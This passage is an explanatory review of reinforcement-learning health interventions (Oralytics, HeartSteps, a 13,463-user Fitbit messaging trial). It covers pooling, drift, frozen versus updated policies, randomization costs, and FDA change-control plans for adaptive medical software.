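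HeartSteps learned separately for each person, whereas Oralytics learned one model for everybody and updated it every Sunday with all data collected so far. Because the algorithm made only 140 decisions per participant, Trella and colleagues expected the reduction in noise from pooling to outweigh the loss of personalization. When they simulated the trial again with and without pooling, participants averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing with it and 69.4 seconds without it. The gain is statistically clear but tiny, and there was practically none among participants who brushed poorly.

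Pooling also affects how the algorithm handles drift. Participants joined over about 20 weeks, so on any Sunday the data came from some people in their first week and others in their last. Pooling would help the algorithm detect a change that affected everyone at once, such as a new season. But if people tired of prompts after a month, the model would average their responses with those of newer participants, because its features did not include time spent in the trial. They did include the share of recent prompts, which could capture some of the fatigue.

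Trella and colleagues also used resampling to check whether the algorithm had learned anything across 16 kinds of situations. They found convincing evidence that prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They also found convincing evidence that prompts did not help in the morning for people who already brushed almost ideally, had received many prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, a morning with poor brushing, many recent prompts and no use of the app, the estimated benefit rose steadily during the trial, but the same trend often appeared in simulations where prompts had no benefit.

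These results don't show how the effect of a prompt changed over time. The first and third situations differ in the time of day as well as the number of recent prompts, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of fatigue. The trial also cannot show whether Oralytics improved brushing overall. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), every participant received the app, and Trella and colleagues leave the main health analysis to separate work.

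The trial revealed a practical obstacle to fast adaptation. Every morning the system scheduled prompts for the rest of each participant's 70 days, but a phone downloaded the new schedule only when its owner opened the app. Scheduling prompts in advance kept them going when the server failed, which happened twice and affected 23 and 24 participants. But people who lost interest and stopped opening the app kept getting prompts from an old schedule, although their response was the most likely to have changed.

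A larger trial should show whether the coaching works. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a registry listing, gives a planned enrolment of 230 people from January 2026. According to MedPath, the control group will receive standard instruction and feedback on brushing for 19 weeks, and the other group will also get coaching from an RL algorithm. Because this design compares coaching with no coaching, it will not show how much the algorithm's continued learning contributes to any benefit.

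### A trial with 13,463 Fitbit users

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far, reported in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. They randomly assigned 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group received no study messages. The other three received one message a day, chosen at random in one group, by a fixed rule based on a survey at the start in another, and by an RL algorithm in the third. Researchers retrained the algorithm every week on all the data from its group. It chose among six themes, such as planning or social support, and two times of day. The table gives the RL group's advantage in daily steps over each of the other groups.

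| Compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rule | 238 | 135 |

All the differences were statistically significant in the first month, but in the second month, the main outcome, only the difference from the group without messages remained significant. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage over the fixed rule ran from about −25 to 295 steps, so the benefit may have persisted or disappeared. The analysis covers only 57% of participants, mostly because others withdrew, were ineligible or had missing step counts.

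The trial doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that fixed rules struggle because human behaviour keeps changing. The fixed rule came from a theory about what keeps people from exercising and had not been trained on step counts. It did no better than random messages even in the first month, so it may simply have been a poor rule. The RL policy had the advantages of learning from results and of continuing to learn, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

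Some details suggest that the first advantage was more important. The features that most influenced the RL policy were activity before the study, weight and age, which hardly change in two months, so a policy frozen after a few weeks might have done nearly as well. The algorithm could also do little about fatigue. It had to send a message every day, and its reward covered only the next 24 hours, so it could neither give users a break nor learn that they needed one.

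### Comparison with a frozen policy

A better test would give two groups the same trained policy, then keep updating it for one group and freeze it for the other. Both groups should keep the same amount of random variation, or the frozen policy could do better just because it tries fewer alternatives. None of the trials described here included a group with a frozen policy. The closest comparison is in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, 2026), where prompt times that adapted to users achieved better coverage than fixed times based on users' reports. However, the fixed times were not a frozen version of the learned ones.

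If the updated policy did better, the reason might be that it learned from more data, which would help even without drift. To reduce this problem, researchers could start with a policy trained on so much data that more data from the same conditions would hardly improve it. They could also check whether the updated policy's advantage appears after a known change, such as the start of winter.

Such a trial would have to be large. The Fitbit trial had about 2,000 analysed users per group, and its comparison with the fixed rule had a standard error of 81.5 steps. With the same noise, a trial would need about 5,700 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 135 steps. If updating added only 50 steps to what a good frozen policy achieves, the trial would need about 42,000 users per group.

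These numbers are calculated as if users were independent, which is not true when an algorithm pools their data. One user's lucky response changes the messages that everyone else receives. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) points out that running the same algorithm twice on the same population typically gives different rewards. Lee and colleagues warn that some of their standard errors may be too small. Running several copies of the algorithm, each with its own users, would show how much the results vary.

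Researchers can get a cheaper but rougher answer from existing trials. HeartSteps recorded the probability of each action it took, so importance sampling can estimate how a frozen policy would have done at each decision. Because the minimum probability was 0.1, no single decision gets a weight above 10, and the estimate is far more stable than one for a whole sepsis stay. But this method compares the policies on people who have been living with the updated one. If the frozen policy would have sent more prompts and worn people out, the estimate would not include that effect.

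### The cost of continued randomization

Researchers can evaluate a frozen policy and detect later changes only if the algorithm keeps varying its actions. Ghosh and colleagues add that randomization makes the data more useful for designing the next trial, when people may respond differently. But randomization also means that participants get some prompts they don't need and miss some that would help.

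To illustrate the trade-off, suppose prompts have stopped working for a HeartSteps user, so the algorithm sends them with the lowest permitted probability $p$. The prompts then start working again and add 167 steps, as they did at the beginning of the first trial. Suppose also that half-hour step counts have a standard deviation of 400. The number of decisions needed to detect the change is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$. The table uses five decisions a day and an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level.

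| Lowest probability | Useless prompts in 90 days without a change | Days to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 225 | 36 |
| 20% | 90 | 56 |
| 10% | 45 | 100 |
| 1% | 4 or 5 | about 900 |

With a minimum of 10%, detection takes longer than the 90-day trial. Raising it to 20% nearly halves the delay but doubles the number of useless prompts. If 72 users changed at the same moment and the algorithm pooled their data, it would detect the change in under two days with a 10% minimum. Pooling would not provide this advantage if users recovered from fatigue at different times.

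Randomization can also cause drift. Gazi and colleagues note that intervening too often leads to habituation and makes people disengage. The prompts an algorithm sends to check whether a user is still tired of being prompted may therefore prolong the fatigue.

It is unclear how often the algorithm in the Fitbit trial chose messages at random. Lee and colleagues' definition puts the share at 70–80%, but a later remark implies 20–30%. If the first figure is right, the policy achieved its gains while choosing only about a quarter of the messages, and less randomization might have produced larger gains.

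### Updating medical software after approval

In the United States, software that doses a drug must undergo review as a medical device, which an app that only encourages walking can usually avoid. Researchers also have less freedom to experiment in trials of drug-dosing software. For example, the proof-of-concept trial in type 2 diabetes mentioned in the first section tested a policy that researchers had trained beforehand on hospital records, so it provides no evidence about learning during use.

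Normally, the maker of an approved device needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance on AI software, finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make, and it allows updates to differ between hospitals or patients. Updates must not change the device's intended use.

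A policy that keeps learning could in principle fit such a plan. The maker of an insulin policy might fix the inputs, the dose limits, the update schedule and the tests each new version must pass. Weekly retraining within those limits would not need a new application, but extending the policy to another drug or a new patient group probably would.

Oralytics was under a similar constraint, because trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their methods in advance. Trella and colleagues therefore specified before the trial how the algorithm would update and what it would do if data were missing or the server failed. Server failures are easier to plan for than drift, because a plan can only include changes that somebody foresaw.

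Zhao recommends that substantial drift trigger a review, a return to an earlier version of the algorithm or a new prospective evaluation. Returning to an earlier version is the right response to a faulty update, but if the patients have changed, that version may suit them even less than the current one.
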